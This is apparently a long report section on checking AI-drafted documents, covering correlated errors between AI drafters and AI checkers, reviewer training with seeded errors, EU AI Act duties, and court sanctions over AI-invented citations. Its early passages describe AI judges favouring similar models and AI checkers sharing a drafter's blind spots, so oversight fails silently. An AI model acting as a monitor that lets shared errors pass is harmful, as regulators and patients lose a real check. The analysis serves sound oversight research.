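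*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Elliot Kim and colleagues, 2025) measured this tendency across more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if each had picked at random among three wrong options. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel and colleagues, 2025) found that models acting as judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them. Both studies used models that are now old, and neither tested the review of long documents, so they show that the problem exists but not how large it is for a licence application.

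Suppose an AI checker that catches 90% of errors reviews the earlier example of a report with 10 errors. If it is equally likely to catch each one, an average of 1 remains. But if 4 of the errors come from a misunderstanding that the checker shares, it catches none of those and 90% of the other 6, leaving an average of 4.6. Running the same checker again would hardly help because it would still miss those 4, and its clean results could falsely reassure a reviewer.

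A separate tool can still catch errors that the drafting tool missed, and in the *Context Engineering* example it caught nearly all of them. A company can improve its chances of catching errors by using a different model, giving it the original documents instead of the retrieved passages, and asking it to look for evidence against each claim. But it cannot assume that three rounds of AI checking are three independent reviews, as Feldman's filings in *Flycatcher* showed.

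Shared errors become more serious if the regulator also uses AI. Slides from the NRC show staff testing prompts that summarise applications and sort their technical sections into three groups under the agency's guidance on a "graded approach". If the groups determine how closely staff read each section, one that the model misjudges could get less scrutiny than it needs. According to FedScoop's *Energy Department speeds up nuclear regulatory process with AI*, Nicholas Buggs, an NRC technology official, said that experts are "always validating" the output.

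*AI Application for Accelerating NRC Licensing Reviews* (Dave, 2026) proposes that AI agents also handle routine exchanges between applicants and the NRC. An analysis of more than 1,200 documents found that 95% of these exchanges involved no issue that would block an application. Dave projects that a review would take 15 months and cost $28 million, compared with seven years and $500 million for an earlier NuScale application. But the regulator may be able to identify the other 5% only by asking the questions and having an expert read the answers. If the applicant's agent and the regulator's agent share a misunderstanding, they will settle the question without an expert seeing it.

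The NRC may also have fewer people able to notice. In October 2026 it finalised a rule that lets applicants reuse safety analyses and test data from Department of Energy projects, which should make conversions like Gordian's more common. The agency says it will still review each application independently, but Commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress in May that the staff it had lost were "the very senior, most experienced folks", according to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD*.

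## How are reviewers trained to verify AI output, and does it work?

Reviewers need training to do the harder checks that software leaves to them, such as whether a table supports a conclusion. Training ranges from a few minutes of reading about language models to repeated practice on drafts with known errors. Short lessons about AI have had mixed results. Practice followed by the right answers looks more promising, but researchers have tested it mainly on quiz questions and diagnoses, which have short, easily scored answers.

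Research on AI drafting tools often doesn't measure whether people find the tools' errors. *From authoring to editing*, which proposes the skills that trainee doctors need to edit AI-written notes, points out that relying on a human reviewer assumes that the reviewer is good at the task and that the review happens. It argues that the published evidence on these tools supports neither assumption, because the studies concentrate on documentation time and workload.

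### General teaching about AI

A typical AI-literacy session explains how language models produce text by predicting the next word, shows some hallucinations, gives advice on prompts and tells people to verify the output. This training is cheap, and the same session can serve every department.

Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, tested a very short AI literacy intervention on 36 Estonian students in their last year of school. Nineteen spent about four minutes reading a text on how ChatGPT works, its limitations and how to use it wisely, with screenshots of hallucinations. The other 17 read a general introduction. All the students then worked on eight maths puzzles, each with a recommendation from ChatGPT. Four of the recommendations were wrong.

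Students who had read the full text accepted 49% of the wrong recommendations, compared with 56% in the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They also rejected 37% of the correct recommendations, compared with 19%, a statistically significant difference. Overall, they judged about 57% of the recommendations correctly, compared with 63% in the other group. The text seems to have made them warier without making them better at telling good answers from bad ones. They still felt better informed about how ChatGPT works and how to use it, so a feedback form at the end of the session would have made the text look effective.

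The experiment had too few students to rule out that the text prevented some errors. Puppart and Aru also cite two earlier experiments, neither using ChatGPT, in which short texts did reduce over-reliance.

Telling people to be sceptical may not help either. TRR 318's *Do warnings help with detecting incorrect advice from AI?* describes experiments by Tobias Peters and Ingrid Scharlau in which people classified images while an AI system gave them advice that got worse as the task went on. Telling them to be sceptical did not improve their performance and tended to worsen it.

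A classroom workshop had better results. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026), pupils who had attended the workshop were better at managing their use of a language model in a science task two days later. Part of the test was whether they would accept a suggested prompt that left out information the task required, which is similar to checking a draft for omissions. But attendance depended on class timetables, so the groups may have differed from the start, and nobody tested whether the effect lasted.

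### Physicians with 20 hours of training

Professionals with much longer training can still be misled. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of AI-literacy training, which covered what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate output critically.

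Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT along with their usual reference sources. For half of the physicians, the researchers had deliberately put errors into the recommendations for three of the cases.

Physicians offered the flawed recommendations scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for those offered error-free ones. The adjusted difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The first group also put the right diagnosis first less often (76.1% compared with 90.5%).

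These scores are averages over all six cases, including the three without planted errors. If the groups did equally well on those three, the gap on the other three was about 28 points. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, so some physicians may have avoided the errors by not looking at the advice, which someone reviewing an AI-written report can't do.

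The trial shows that physicians can still be misled after training, but it can't show whether the training helped, because every participant had taken the course. Untrained physicians might have done even worse. To measure the course's effect, researchers would have to randomly assign who takes it and then show everyone the same wrong advice.

*The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* reports a companion trial in which, again, all the physicians had received AI training. Those who could use a language model scored 71.4%, compared with 42.6% for those who could not, so the difference measures the value of the tool, not the training. The model alone scored 11.5 points higher than the physicians who used it, which suggests that they did not make full use of its correct advice.

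*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* tested an aid to supplement training. The researchers gave 72 AI-trained physicians six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, again with deliberate errors in three. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on benchmark tests and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a traffic light. The rating averaged the judgements of three other kinds of language model. Physicians who saw these cues scored 7.6 points higher than those who did not (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

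The result suggests that trained people still benefit from a signal about where to look. But if the models behind the traffic light make the same mistake as the first model, the reviewer sees a green light beside a wrong answer.

### Drills in tracing claims to sources

Source-tracing drills teach reviewers to do what the courts expect of a lawyer who cites a case. The trainer hands over one page of an AI draft and the complete source documents. For each claim, the reviewer:

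- finds the passage or table that should support it and notes the page
- copies out the relevant value or sentence
- marks the claim as supported, contradicted or without a source
- explains, if the claim is a conclusion, how it follows from the data.

To practise finding omissions, the reviewer then chooses a source table and checks whether the draft includes everything it should.

The evidence for such drills is indirect. In the experiment by Irons and colleagues, people who could compare an answer with its source caught far more errors than those who saw only an AI explanation, but nobody had trained them to make the comparison. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) summarises another study, *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026), in which 77 people answered a quiz, summarised articles and planned trips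 with a language model into which the researchers had inserted plausible misinformation. According to that summary, those who relied on the model least made sure they understood the task first and went through the material in detail. Those who relied on it too much often skipped that first step, copied whole paragraphs, and accepted misinformation even after hesitating over it.

These habits are a sensible basis for a drill, and a trainer can observe them. A reviewer who hesitates over a sentence and then moves on could learn to open the source instead. But the study does not show that teaching the habits would work, because careful people may have both better habits and more knowledge.

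A drill can also focus on the mistakes that a particular tool tends to make. Reviewers of Gordian's nuclear documents, for instance, could practise telling a safety limit from an operating range. *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori et al., 2025) reports that attempts to teach people a model's failure patterns have not fully succeeded so far. The paper found that such patterns exist, but that teaching them depends on better automated methods for discovering them. It also recommends testing whether people can use a pattern to predict where the model is likely to be wrong. A company could start more simply, by collecting patterns from its own reviewers' corrections, although this would leave out any kind of error that all of them miss.

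### Practice with seeded errors and feedback

Reviewers learn little from the errors they miss in ordinary work because usually nobody points them out. In seeded-error practice, a trainer plants mistakes in a draft and the reviewer checks it against the sources. The trainer then goes through every error the reviewer found or missed. For each missed error, they open the source together and work out which step would have exposed it. The reviewer later repeats the exercise with a different document, because reusing the first one would partly test memory.

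*"Always verify AI" trains students to trust it more, not less* (2026), an opinion piece, argues that as models improve, students who check an answer usually find nothing wrong and gradually learn to trust the model. Seeding errors ensures that students regularly find mistakes when they check.

The best recent evidence that feedback matters comes from *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026). In the basic version of the experiments, people answered 30 two-choice questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with a chatbot that argued for a particular answer. Over the first four conversations, the chatbot argued for the right answer every time, half of the time or never. The fifth conversation showed how much people trusted it by then.

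When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they followed the chatbot 67% of the time if it had always been right and 21% of the time if it had always been wrong. Without this feedback, they followed the accurate chatbot 38% of the time and the inaccurate one 48% of the time, and the researchers concluded that the two were equally persuasive. So after four conversations with a chatbot that was always wrong, participants had not learned that it was unreliable unless they were told the correct answers.

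With feedback, people mainly learned how far to trust the adviser. Reviewers would learn in the same way to place a great deal of trust in a drafting tool that is right 98% of the time. That trust would be justified on average, but it would not help them find the other 2%. Jones and colleagues also found little sign that people are harder to persuade of false claims than true ones, except when they were already very confident in their answer. Feedback after review practice therefore has to explain each error, because a score alone might only teach reviewers how good the tool is.

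Other evidence for feedback is more tentative. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) re-analysed the experiments in Vaccaro's review, which had found that people working with AI did slightly worse on average than whichever of the two did better alone. Participants were told the right answers as they went along in only 10 of the 74 studies. The combination tended to do better in these studies, though the difference was uncertain.

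Feedback made a clearer difference when the AI system also explained its answers. With explanations but no feedback, the human and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone by 0.31 standard deviations. With both explanations and feedback, they did better by 0.30, although the estimate was uncertain enough that there may be no benefit. This may help explain why explanations have such a poor record, since people need to find out when an explanation was wrong before they can learn how much to trust the next one. But Berger and colleagues compared different studies, none of which varied the feedback itself, so another difference between the studies could account for the pattern.

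Practising with the AI system may also be better than practising without it. In *Tool and Trainer?* (2025), an experiment on cancer diagnosis, novices who trained with AI assistance were later better at telling correct AI recommendations from incorrect ones than novices who trained without it. This comparison does not show how much feedback contributed.

No participant in these experiments was asked to review a long document. A company that introduces seeded-error practice should therefore measure whether it works, ideally by training half of its reviewers first and comparing both halves on the same test.

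### Forming a view before reading the draft

Reviewers can protect themselves from anchoring by working out their own answer before reading the AI draft. For a clinical study report, the reviewer reads the main tables and writes a few lines on the main result, the most important safety concern and what the report must contain. The reviewer then opens the draft and accounts for every difference. A lawyer can look up the leading cases on a question before reading the brief. The reviewer's own notes also help reveal omissions.

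In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, participants interpreted X-rays and then saw an AI system's decision and a heat map. Their accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 points when it was wrong. Among students, the fall was 9.6 points. Some people therefore gave up a correct answer even after interpreting the X-ray themselves, and those with the least experience were the most likely to do so.

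The gain from correct advice was larger than the loss from wrong advice, but the net effect depends on how often the AI is right. Participants gave their own view before seeing the AI's decision, so the study can't show whether they would have done worse if they had seen it first.

*Judge first, then ask*, a teaching module, recommends that people make their own judgement before asking the AI. It bases this advice on a reanalysis of ten datasets in which people and AI judged independently and the researchers combined the results. Berger and colleagues likewise describe the benefits of combining independent judgements as well documented. Diagnoses and numbers are easy to combine, but when a reviewer's notes disagree with a draft report, someone has to decide what to do. The safest rule is to check the source before changing either.

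The method takes time, and a reviewer cannot form an independent view of every sentence in a long report. It makes most sense for the few conclusions that a regulator or judge will rely on.

### Deliberate failures and practice without AI

Flight instructors can make an automated system fail in a simulator, so that pilots must notice the failure and take over. Stein reports that such training reduces automation bias more than warnings alone do, although some bias remains. His evidence comes from a review of earlier research. Pilots facing an alarm also have a rather different task from someone reading a licence application.

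The equivalent for document review would be to make the whole tool fail rather than plant a single wrong number. A trainer could have the AI draft a chapter from an outdated table, make its source links point to an old version of a document, or switch off its warnings about missing sections. Switching off the warnings would teach reviewers not to assume that a draft is complete because no warning appears. Afterwards, the trainer should explain what failed and how the reviewer could have noticed.

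To address Stein's worry about skill loss, reviewers could also practice without AI. Every few months, one reviewer could check a section against its sources with no AI summary, flags or links, while a colleague checks the same section with the usual software. Comparing what they find would show what the software helps people catch and what it causes them to miss. A reviewer who no longer knows where to start without the software has probably begun to lose the skill.

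*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) found that people judged whether information was true much better with a chatbot's help, but became worse at doing so on their own over four weeks. Their accuracy straight after using the chatbot fell by 7.7 percentage points per step, compared with 3.5 points for their accuracy before using it. The researchers think tiredness within a session may explain part of the sharper fall. The study did not test whether regular practice without AI would have prevented this decline.

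### Testing a reviewer with seeded errors

The same planted mistakes can measure a reviewer's catch rate. A simple test has five steps:

1. Copy an approved document that somebody has already checked thoroughly.
2. Plant errors of each kind, including omissions, and record where each one is, the original wording and the source that exposes it.
3. Give the copy to the reviewer with the usual sources, software and time.
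4. Compare the reviewer's list with the record, and check every other flag against the sources in case it is a real error.
5. Discuss the results with the reviewer and withdraw the copy.

Suppose a reviewer catches 16 of 20 seeded errors, a catch rate of 80%. The reviewer's true rate could be quite different, because the score also depends on how hard those errors were to spot and how well the reviewer worked that day. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 56% to 94%. A reviewer at the bottom of that range misses 44% of errors and one at the top misses 6%, so one short test is not enough to certify a reviewer.

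A pass mark has the same problem. The table shows how often reviewers with different true catch rates would find at least 16 of 20 errors.

| True catch rate | Chance of passing |
|---|---|
| 60% | 5% |
| 70% | 24% |
| 80% | 63% |
| 90% | 96% |

With this pass mark, more than a third of reviewers who actually catch 80% of errors would fail, and almost a quarter of those who catch 70% would pass. Longer tests improve precision slowly. If a reviewer catches 80 of 100 errors over several tests, the interval narrows only to about 71% to 87%. A single short test is still useful for training because it shows which errors the reviewer missed, and it can reveal someone who is barely checking.

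Trainers should score each kind of error separately, because some kinds are much harder to find. A reviewer who catches all 10 wrong numbers but only 6 of 10 wrong inferences scores 16 out of 20 overall, and needs help with the subject more than with concentration.

Planted errors may also differ from real ones. *Error Detection in Emergency Radiology Reports Using a Large Language Model* used reports with 127 planted errors to compare AI models and human readers. The researchers acknowledge that planted errors cannot match the variety of real ones, and that theirs were more frequent than errors in ordinary work. In 800 consecutive real reports, they found 117 errors, most commonly omissions. A test that contains only false statements would leave out the most common kind of error in those reports.

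Putting many errors in a short text makes a test efficient, but it also keeps reviewers alert. Someone who finds three errors on the first page will read the second more carefully. At a realistic rate of one wrong claim in a hundred, a test with 20 errors would need 2,000 claims. A company could get closer to normal conditions by planting one or two errors in each of many documents over a year and adding up the results.

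### False alarms

A reviewer can catch every seeded error by flagging every sentence, so a test also has to count false alarms. Suppose the test document makes 500 claims. The reviewer flags 36 of them, and 16 of those are seeded errors. Of the other 20, 4 are real errors that nobody knew about and 16 are correct. Those 16 false alarms are only about 3% of the correct claims, but 44% of the flags.

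In the radiology study, only 56.5% of the software's alerts on real reports were right, yet AI-assisted checking was still faster than proofreading by people alone. A false alarm does little harm if the reviewer checks the source and dismisses it, but changing the sentence without checking can introduce an error. Tests should therefore distinguish between questioning a sentence and changing it, and count a wrong change as a new error.

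The 4 real errors the reviewer found can also be used to estimate how many remain. If the reviewer catches real errors as often as seeded ones, about 80% of the time, the document had about 5 real errors and 1 is left. This estimate is rough because the true catch rate is uncertain, and it is too low if real errors are harder to find than seeded ones.

### Keeping seeded errors out of the final document

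Testing reviewers with planted errors does more harm than good if a false dose stays in a clinical report. It is safest to plant errors only in a separate copy that is marked as a test in its file name and on every page, and to store that copy where nobody can submit it. If the reviewer finds real errors in the copy, someone corrects them by hand in the live document.

The drawback is that reviewers know they are taking a test and probably look harder than usual. To learn how they work on an ordinary afternoon, the company would have to plant errors in drafts that they believe are real. This is riskier, and needs stricter controls:

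- One person keeps the list of seeded errors and does not take part in the review.
- The document system blocks sign-off until that person has closed every item on the list.
- Software compares the final version with a saved clean copy, so that any leftover error appears as a difference.
- Reviewers know that the company seeds errors from time to time, but not when.

A seeded error can spread beyond the draft. If a draft contains a false patient number, a colleague may copy it into the summary before the review is over, and correcting the draft will not correct the summary. The search for seeded errors should therefore cover every document that drew on the draft. Planting a false citation in a court filing is hard to justify. If it reached the judge, the firm could hardly call it an honest mistake, and it can test its lawyers just as well on an old brief.

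### A precedent from translation

Translation agencies have dealt with a similar problem for years, because machine translation also produces fluent text that a person has to correct. They call this work post-editing, and the international standard ISO 18587:2017 sets requirements for the process and for the people who do it.

The standard covers full post-editing, which aims for a result comparable to a human translation, and distinguishes it from light post-editing, which aims only for a text that readers can understand. The label "reviewed by a human" has no such levels. If drug companies and law firms had agreed names for levels of review, a user who expected every source to be checked would be less likely to get only a proofread document.

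Post-editors need much the same competences as translators, including command of both languages, research skills and knowledge of the subject. They can qualify with a degree in translation, with another degree and two years of full-time professional experience, or with five years of experience. By the same standard, whoever reviews an AI-written clinical report should be able to write one. That would rule out giving review to beginners, which might be tempting when software does the drafting.

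The precedent has limits. A post-editor can compare the translation with the whole source text, sentence by sentence, whereas a report may condense thousands of pages of source material. Qualifications also do not show how many errors a person catches, so an organisation that adopted similar requirements would still need to test its reviewers.

### What the EU AI Act requires

Two articles of the AI Act deal with training for organisations that use AI. Article 4 applies to providers and deployers of AI systems in general, while Article 26(2) applies to deployers of high-risk systems. Amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026 weakened Article 4 and delayed Article 26(2).

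Article 4 of the EU AI Act originally required organisations to do their best to ensure that their staff had sufficient AI literacy. They now have to take measures to support its development, as Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Defer And Clarify Obligations* (2026) explains. The duty also covers other people who operate AI systems on the organisation's behalf. According to Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the Commission had first proposed removing the duty from companies altogether, but lawmakers kept this softer version.

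According to Mondaq's *The Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force Today* (2026), an organisation should be able to show what training it provides, but it does not have to certify that each employee has reached a certain level. A short text like the one in the Estonian experiment might count as such training, even though it did not clearly reduce over-reliance. The amendment is easier to defend for staff who only use AI to tidy emails than for those who check a dose.

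Article 26(2) is more demanding. It requires deployers of high-risk systems to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. This requirement will apply from 2 December 2027, instead of 2 August 2026, to stand-alone systems in listed areas such as employment, education and critical infrastructure. It will apply from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products that EU safety law already covers.

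Not every AI system in those areas is high-risk. Software that selects job applicants can be, but a tool that drafts clinical study reports probably is not. Most reviewers of AI-written documents will therefore be covered only by Article 4. Neither article specifies a test of whether trained reviewers catch errors.

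## Who in an organisation answers for AI-assisted work?

Even a trained reviewer will miss some errors, and somebody has to answer for them. In *Leiske v. Kidd*, decided on 13 November 2026, the Delaware Court of Chancery, which hears many disputes between American companies, fined a senior partner at a law firm for such errors but excused the firm.

### The partner paid and the firm did not

Richard Rollo, a partner at Richards, Layton & Finger, used a generative AI tool to draft and condense arguments in a brief. According to The Legal 500's *Law Firm Escapes Sanctions By Having Clear Policy For Use Of AI* (2026), he left the citation check to a junior lawyer and a paralegal and filed the brief without verifying the authorities himself. Five days later, the other side pointed out invented quotations and legal claims that the cited cases did not support.

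In a first letter to the court, Rollo blamed an oversight in the paralegal's check, but Vice Chancellor Lori Will did not accept this. She wrote in her July order, *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al* (Will, 2026), that the duty to make a reasonable inquiry is "nondelegable", so a lawyer cannot meet it by relying on a paralegal or an AI program. Her November decision allows senior lawyers to have others check citations, but whoever signs must make sure that somebody has read the authorities and that they support the argument. This seems slightly looser than the Sixth Circuit's rule in *Whiting*, which requires a lawyer to personally read every citation.

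Rollo's side made things worse with its correction, which deleted the quotation marks around the invented quotations but kept the false descriptions of the cases. For example, the corrected brief still cited *Perconti* for the idea that company managers' financial interests usually align with the company's, but that decision was about using company money for personal benefit and did not discuss the idea. Will fined Rollo $2,500, which he had to pay himself. Krebs (2026), in *Richards Layton Atty Fined For AI Gaffe, Firm Not Sanctioned*, reports that Will found a lack of care.

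The Delaware rule makes a law firm jointly responsible for violations by its partners, associates and employees unless there are "exceptional circumstances". To decide whether to excuse the firm, the court asked whether it had made reasonable efforts to ensure that its lawyers complied. The firm had banned unapproved AI tools in March 2023 and set up a working group the next year. Its July 2025 policy required an experienced lawyer to review AI output for accuracy and completeness, and more than 200 employees had completed its ethics training by January 2026. The court concluded that the firm "did the right thing" and that one lawyer had bypassed its controls.

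A policy and a list of course attendees show what the firm told its lawyers to do, not how often they did it, though it is reasonable to reward a firm for training its staff. The court decided the matter on written statements, without hearing witnesses. *Richards Layton Under Fire Amid Bid To Avoid AI Sanctions* (Krebs, 2026) reports that in August another firm had asked to submit more facts about what it called inconsistencies in the first firm's account. The lawyer who bypassed the controls also chaired the firm's AI subcommittee and was piloting a tool that the firm had not approved for general use. A firm that lets its AI enthusiasts test new tools on real cases needs someone else to supervise the tests.

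The Illinois firm in *Jordan* also had an AI policy but still had to pay. It had asked to bear any fine itself, so the two cases do not show that a better policy would have spared it from paying.

### When several lawyers sign

Courts differ on how to treat a lawyer who signs work that others prepared. American courts often require an out-of-state lawyer to work with a local one, who also signs the filings. Keckley (2026) reports that a federal magistrate judge in Delaware found in November that three lawyers had broken professional rules over a brief with invented authorities, but imposed $3,000 sanctions on only two of them. The local lawyer said he had received the brief at the last minute, but took responsibility for its errors.

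A Mississippi lawyer named Ridgeway also took responsibility, but Judge Sharion Aycock sanctioned her. According to the Volokh Conspiracy's *Nonexistent Case Citations on Both Sides* (2026), Ridgeway had discussed the drafts with the out-of-state lawyer who wrote them, but she did not know he used AI and never checked the citations. Aycock found her careless rather than dishonest, and said the case showed the risk of acting as a "rubberstamp". The local lawyer on the other side had given a colleague permission to add his signature, and said he did not know the motions were being filed.

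The Delaware brief arrived late and left the local lawyer little chance to check it, which is a fair reason for leniency. But if late delivery regularly excuses the last signer, the people who draft documents have less reason to finish on time. A local lawyer who receives a brief late can refuse to file it or ask the court for another day.

Having several people sign a document does not ensure that any of them has checked it. In a Kansas patent case, five lawyers signed two filings with false citations. One had written the filings with ChatGPT, and his partners never read them, according to National Law Review's *Judge Issues Public Admonition + $12,000 Sanctions for Hallucinations*. An associate made a few changes but had not been asked to check citations, and the local counsel looked the document over briefly. The US District Court for the District of Kansas found that all five had broken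 Rule 11, though it released one from further sanctions. It fined the drafter $5,000 and revoked his permission to appear in that court, and it fined other signers the remaining $7,000.

### Six ways to assign responsibility

Organisations and regulators outside the courts have other ways to decide who answers for a document. They often combine several of the models below.

| Who answers | Who usually bears the penalty | How it can fail |
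|---|---|---|
| The person who signs | The signer | The signer relies on others, or lets them use the signature |
| An independent department, such as a quality unit | The company | The department checks the form but does not know the subject, and drafters rely on it |
| A publicly named editor | The publisher | The editor's name appears on more texts than one person can check |
| A named senior manager | The manager, the firm or both | The manager is too far from the work to notice that reviews have become careless |
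| The firm as a whole | The firm | Nobody in particular has to act, or the firm uses its policy as a defence |
| The AI supplier, through a contract | The client first; the supplier only as far as the contract allows | The regulator still holds the client responsible |

The signer model is simple and gives one person a strong reason to check, but it works only if signers control the use of their signatures. Greenberg Traurig's *Three Strikes And You're Out* (2026) describes a New York lawyer who let others use his login to file papers that he had not written, reviewed or authorised. One of them still contained a line from the AI tool introducing a "more coherent version of the text". The magistrate judge treated this as evidence that he had abandoned his duties. A firm can prevent such filings with fairly little effort by requiring the signer to approve the exact final version from their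 own account.

A quality unit, which the FDA told Purolea to use, does not have to meet the drafter's deadline, so it can more easily reject a document. But if the unit fails to do its job, the FDA sends the warning letter to the company. American drug law can also hold the company's executives liable. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a supermarket chain's president, who had been fined $250 over rats in a food warehouse. He was liable because he had the authority to prevent the problem, even though he had delegated the cleaning to others.

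The EU's labelling exception depends on someone holding editorial responsibility. The business news site Disrupts goes further than the exception requires by both disclosing AI use and naming the editor. The disclosure on its article *Farseer Co-Founder Answers the Bank of England's AI Warning* says that an AI assistant drafted the article from written answers, and that editorial director Mark Walker fact-checked, edited and signed it off. Readers know whom to contact about a mistake, but not which facts he checked or how many other articles he approved that day.

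Holding the firm responsible keeps one employee from bearing the whole cost, and the firm is usually better able to pay. Mealey's *Lawyer, Firm Sanctioned $3,000, Must Pay Attorney Fees For Fake Cites, Conduct* (2025) reports that a federal judge in Colorado sanctioned a lawyer and her firm $3,000 and ordered them to pay the other side's legal fees, after her response to a warning about fake citations prolonged the case. But in a large organisation, holding the firm responsible may not identify anyone who can fix the problem. Mondaq's *Cultures Reshaped By Automation* observes that responsibility for AI is typically spread across technology, operations, compliance and risk departments. Each may have done its own part without anyone looking at the finished document.

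### Named senior managers in UK finance

British financial regulators try to prevent this by assigning responsibilities to named people. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and insurers, explains in its *Review of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime (SM&CR)* (2026) that the regime began in 2016 in response to problems that emerged during the financial crisis. Senior managers must take "reasonable steps" to prevent breaches in their areas. They have to organise the work so that somebody competent checks each document, but they do not have to do the checking themselves.

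In October 2026 the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how financial firms treat their customers, published examples of good and poor practice in *AI in financial services* (2026). The examples create no new rules. According to National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services*, good practice includes senior managers finding out about AI risks in their own areas and not treating human oversight as "a box-ticking exercise". Some firms had introduced AI tools before deciding who would oversee them, so staff had no clear way to escalate or challenge problems. Mondaq's *UK FCA Guidance On AI In Financial Services* (2026) advises firms to be ready to explain who oversees each AI model day to day and who is ultimately accountable for its use.

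Those questions are useful for AI-assisted documents too. The person with daily oversight can notice that reviewers have stopped opening the sources, and the accountable manager can hire another reviewer or move a deadline. If one person has both jobs, perhaps nobody above them will ask whether the reviews still work.

HCR Law's *FCA’s AI regulation of industry impacts* (2026) reports that the FCA considers it reasonable to expect managers to understand the AI systems in their areas. Managers have objected that they should not have to answer for systems they do not fully understand. For document review, the FCA's expectation seems modest, because a manager can ask how many seeded errors the reviewers caught last quarter without knowing how a language model works.

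Deciding which manager should answer is harder. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard asks about a manager who approved a tool but was not responsible for its later performance, and about one outside the affected department who understood the technology better. The Mills Review, an independent review of AI in retail finance for the FCA, raised a related problem in July 2026. Regulation Tomorrow's *FCA publishes Mills Review into AI* (2026) reports that people generally consider the regime robust when AI supports human decisions, but that the review questions how to apply it as AI systems gain autonomy and the human role changes.

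Regulators have seldom penalised senior managers personally. JD Supra's *Former chief executive of bank fined* reports that the PRA's £118,808 fine against a former bank chief was only the third successful case against a senior manager for breaching the conduct rules since 2016. The case did not concern AI. Fines may be rare because managers have become careful, or because regulators find these cases hard to prove.

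### What a contract with the AI supplier can do

If a drafting tool invents a result, regulators generally hold the company responsible, not its supplier. According to Lewis Silkin's *Building AI The Right Way* (2026), the FCA does not let firms outsource responsibility to algorithms or vendors. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FCA Publishes Good And Poor Practice And Sets Out Its Latest Thinking* (2026) adds that firms answer for the outputs of AI systems they buy as well as those they build. In the drug industry, Thomas Carganico of the consultancy PQE Group told R&D World that responsibility always stays with the life science company, which must audit its suppliers and agree quality terms with them.

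A contract can still require the supplier to report known faults, give notice before changing the model, keep logs and pay some of the client's losses. Notice of changes matters most for reviewers, because their training and sampling results may apply only to the old version. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) record members discussing how little control firms may have over suppliers' updates, which often come at short notice.

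The Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) reports a survey by the Bank of England and the FCA in which 81% of firms relied on supplier assurances and contract terms for their most important third-party AI systems. These assurances do not replace a test on a firm's own documents, because a supplier's average error rate across all clients can be accurate even if the tool does badly on one client's toxicology tables.

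### Is accountability more important than a human in the loop?

In May 2026, *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* reported that officials at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, had suggested that overall accountability matters more than having a human in the loop.

Some people in the industry have similar doubts. The Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026) reports that several participants wanted more emphasis on testing and monitoring the results of whole AI systems. One consortium member suggested that errors might become hard to detect as they grow in number and variety, so firms may have to monitor a system's parts as it runs. These participants' views are not Bank policy.

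The officials have a good point about overall accountability. A reviewer who receives sixty reports a week can only work faster or complain, whereas someone responsible for the whole process can reduce the number, buy better source links or stop using the tool. That person also answers for mistakes that no single reviewer sees, such as an outdated table used in ten documents.

Naming an accountable person does not ensure that anyone checks the documents properly. The Mondaq article on stated and operating controls asks whether a reviewer can reject an output without penalty. It contrasts two reviewers, one who has the time and support to disagree and another who must clear several hundred items by the end of the day. Both may have the same formal authority, but the second can do little except take the blame. The same is true of a senior manager who receives a new responsibility but no budget.

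The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she argues that people with limited control over an automated system can take the blame for its failures, which protects the system and the organisation behind it. Her examples include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the crash of Air France flight 447, after which public accounts focused more on the operators and pilots than on the design of the systems they were using.

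The crumple zone idea does not excuse everyone who signs an AI-assisted document. Rollo had plenty of control, since he chose the tool, knew the brief contained its text and could have read the cases. The paralegal was closer to a crumple zone, but Will's rule against delegating the duty kept the blame from falling on the paralegal.

An employer can still shift blame to junior staff. According to an opinion of the US District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania, a lawyer in a case with at least eight false citations admitted wrongly relying on others' work and fired her firm's junior attorney. Bloomberg Law's *Two More Lawyers Punished for AI Misuse, Including $4,000 Fine* (2026) reports that the judge ordered one lawyer to pay $4,000 and another to share his firm's new AI policy with a local lawyers' group. The junior attorney may have deserved to lose the job, but the firing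 does not show whether that person had the time and instructions to check the citations.

### Does accountability make people check more carefully?

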